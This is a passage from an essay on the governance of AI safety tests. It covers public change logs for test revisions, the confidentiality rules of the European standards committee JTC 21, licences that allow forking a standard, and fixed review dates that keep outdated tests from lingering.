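A public change log should record who proposed each change, who employs them, why the maintainers accepted it and how it affected scores. Maintainers can measure the effect by running the old and new versions on the same models. If a change makes every model look safer, outsiders will know to ask why. For hidden questions, the log can give the number replaced and the effect on scores without revealing the questions.

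JTC 21 falls well short of this. CEN and CENELEC's rules restrict working documents to the bodies involved, and under their code of conduct, participants must not identify each other when they use information from outside the official minutes. Confidentiality may help experts disagree openly with their colleagues, but a committee could publish its members' employers and the reasons for its final decisions without publishing every remark. JTC 21 already opens finished drafts to comments from anyone in a member country, including people who don't belong to a national standards body, as ETUC explains.

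If a standard's maintainers weaken or neglect it, users who have the right to fork it can copy it and develop the copy separately. PyTorch's licence allows this, but formal European standards usually don't, because experts assign the rights to use their contributions to CEN and CENELEC. Even a legal fork of a safety test would lack the original's hidden questions and any official recognition, and people might confuse its scores with the original's. A lab could fork a strict test to make an easier one, so the licence should let people copy the code but not the name.

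Fixed review dates help when companies benefit from leaving an outdated test in place. People who don't maintain the test should review it, and missing the date should have a consequence. Otherwise, anyone who prefers the old version can keep it by delaying the review. For example, regulators and large customers could stop accepting the test's results until someone renews it. But if a test expires automatically, companies that want no test at all could block its renewal. The board's non-funding members could therefore be allowed to extend a test once, for perhaps six months, without the funders' consent.
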